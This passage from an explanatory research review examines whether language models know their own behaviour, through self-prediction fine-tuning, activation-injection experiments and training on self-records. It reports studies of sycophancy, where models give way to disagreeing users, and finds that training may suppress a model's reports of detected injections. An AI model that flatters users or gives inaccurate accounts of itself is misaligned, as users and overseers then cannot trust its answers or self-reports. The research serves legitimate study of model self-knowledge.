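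Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting a behaviour that matters more to users: whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model to predict its own responses also didn't consistently improve its performance on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of itself.

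Blandfort and Pawar later confirmed that the training helps by repeating it on four other models. Accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46% to 74% for Llama 3.3 70B, and by 9 to 36 points for the others. But an improvement alone doesn't show that a model has information others lack, since a second model might improve just as much from the same records.

Even when a model predicts its own responses better than a second model does, the reason may be only that its guesses resemble its responses. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* therefore compared models that were near-copies of each other. The change in GPT-4o's predictions after fine-tuning doesn't establish self-knowledge either, because fine-tuning could have shifted its guesses along with its responses.

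Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without fine-tuning. In one of their four tasks, a model had to predict a particular word of its response, up to the tenth. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = .021), but one result that looks like self-prediction may have another explanation. Models had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers examined the internals of a different model and found that asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. It may therefore have considered the dilemma more carefully, without knowing what it would later decide.

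Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would give a model information that an outsider lacks. But they don't count simulation as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as well as use them. For predicting behaviour, the accuracy of the simulation matters more than this distinction.

### Detecting something inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether models can report a state that he had put in them. He found the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

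A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word. Without the last requirement, a model could write "bread" and then infer what had happened from the out-of-place word in its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection had the most effective strength and came at the most effective stage of the model's calculations. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes.

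Most attempts failed, some strangely. After researchers injected "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations as well as the text.

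Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter the activations of Claude models, but several groups have found similar effects in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability to training on pairs of better and worse replies. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on such pairs.

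Training may also teach models to deny what they detect. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed only the prompt. When a Qwen model first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If a model says it notices nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing it could have reported.

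Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large open models with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, at the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections but correctly named only 14%. Llama 3.1 405B detected 32% and correctly named 13%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

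Even the detection is less specific than it seems. In many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. In one of the better layers, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about an injection into itself than to any of these questions, but some of its yeses clearly had nothing to do with detection.

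Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injected thought from an unusual prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no interference, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called this an injection too. Adding a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, didn't solve the problem. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no interference". These models may detect only that something is odd, whatever its source.

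Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name a word he had injected while they were reading it. They could therefore distinguish the injected word from the text to some extent, but unlike Singh and colleagues, he didn't ask them to classify an odd prompt.

Without such controls, a model that is only reading the text can appear to be introspecting. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a Llama model learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from its activations as it read sentences about right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the words could predict such labels as well as the model did. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did hardly better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

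These experiments show that a model's report can sometimes depend on its activations. But Lindsey's injections were present in the same calculations that produced the answer. Those calculations don't include how often the model gave way to users in other conversations, so a model could detect every injection and still be unable to report that rate.

### Training a model on its own record

Models that can learn to predict single responses may also be able to learn to report rates. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to questions about 151 kinds of behaviour and opinion. They measured how much more often a model endorsed something when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". For example, a model might say yes to both "Would you like more influence?" and "Would you turn down more influence?" Models differ greatly in the topics on which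 they do this, so it is hard to predict one model's pattern from those of other models.

Each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the rate in its record. The researchers then tested the models on 40 kinds of behaviour and opinion that they had left out of the training:

| Model | Original model's predictions and its behaviour | Trained model's predictions and its new behaviour | Trained model's predictions and the original behaviour | Average change in behaviour (points) |
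|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, because a model uses the same weights to describe itself and to act.

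Suppose a model gives way to 30% of users who disagree with it about law. Training teaches it to report 30%, but also makes it firmer, so that it now gives way to only 20%. Its answer was correct for the model that supplied the record and is now 10 points too high. What happens to the correlation depends on whether its behaviour changes in the same way for other subjects:

| Subject | Rate before training, which the model learns to report | New rate if the change is even | New rate if the change is uneven |
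|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| History | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Biology | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Bias of the reports (points) | | +10 | +10 |
| Correlation with the reports | | 1 | .19 |

A researcher who checks only the correlation will miss the error if the change is even. An uneven change also destroys most of the ranking.

Llama's behaviour changed most, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour than with its old behaviour. The correlations therefore don't support Blandfort and Pawar's claim that Llama partly describes its old behaviour. Only Qwen's predictions clearly fitted the old behaviour better. Llama's predictions may still have been too high or too low on average.

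One remedy is to measure the trained model's behaviour and train the original model again on the new record. In the example, the second round would teach the model to say that it gives way to 20% of users. If the resulting model gave way to 21%, its report would be nearly right. The procedure succeeds if it produces a model whose behaviour matches what it has learned to say. Gemma came close after one round because its behaviour hardly changed, but other models might not reach a match.

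The improvement also did not extend to most of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests of behaviour, where models had done no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The exception was discrimination, where the correlation between plain self-reports and behaviour rose by .04 to .41 in all four models. Some of this rise was unrelated to self-knowledge, because training had made three of the models behave more typically, so other models' records also predicted their behaviour better. After Blandfort and Pawar subtracted the change in how well other models' records predicted behaviour, gains of .07 to .29 remained.

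The knowledge and sycophancy tests showed no consistent gain, and Gemma's correlation for sycophancy fell from −.11 to −.34. Results with the exact test questions were also erratic. On the test of forbidden tools, Gemma's correlation rose from .12 to .72 while Llama's fell from .51 to −.13. These figures come from the preparatory part of the study, so changes in single models deserve little weight.

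Practice at predicting single responses didn't help either. Llama became much better at that task, but its average correlation for plain self-reports rose only from .18 to .19. In the other three models, that average changed by no more than .07.

### Which facts a model can report

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions ask for different kinds of fact. Take a model that often asks users for clarification:

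| Question to the model | What it needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| "Do you prefer to ask or to guess?", after training that made it nearly always ask | One tendency that is the same in every situation |
| "Would your reply to this request contain a question?" | The calculation that would produce this reply |
| "Do you detect an injected thought about questions?" | Activations that are present as it answers |
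| "How much more often do you ask about bookings than about programming?" | A comparison of rates across many separate conversations |

Training can supply the answer to the first question along with the behaviour. For the next two, the information is available while the model is answering, although models often fail to report it. The fourth is the kind of question on which models did so badly in Blandfort and Pawar's main tests. Their fine-tuned models had some success at predicting such rates for kinds of question that were new to them, but those models had learned from thousands of measured examples, and most of what they learned didn't help on other tests.

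A model might also estimate how often it behaves in a certain way by predicting its response to many requests one at a time and averaging the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest comparing this method with asking for the rate directly. If averaging worked better, the difficulty would lie in combining the predictions rather than in making them. Someone would still have to supply a representative set of requests, and, as Binder and colleagues point out about their own task, anyone who has the prompt can run the model on it instead.
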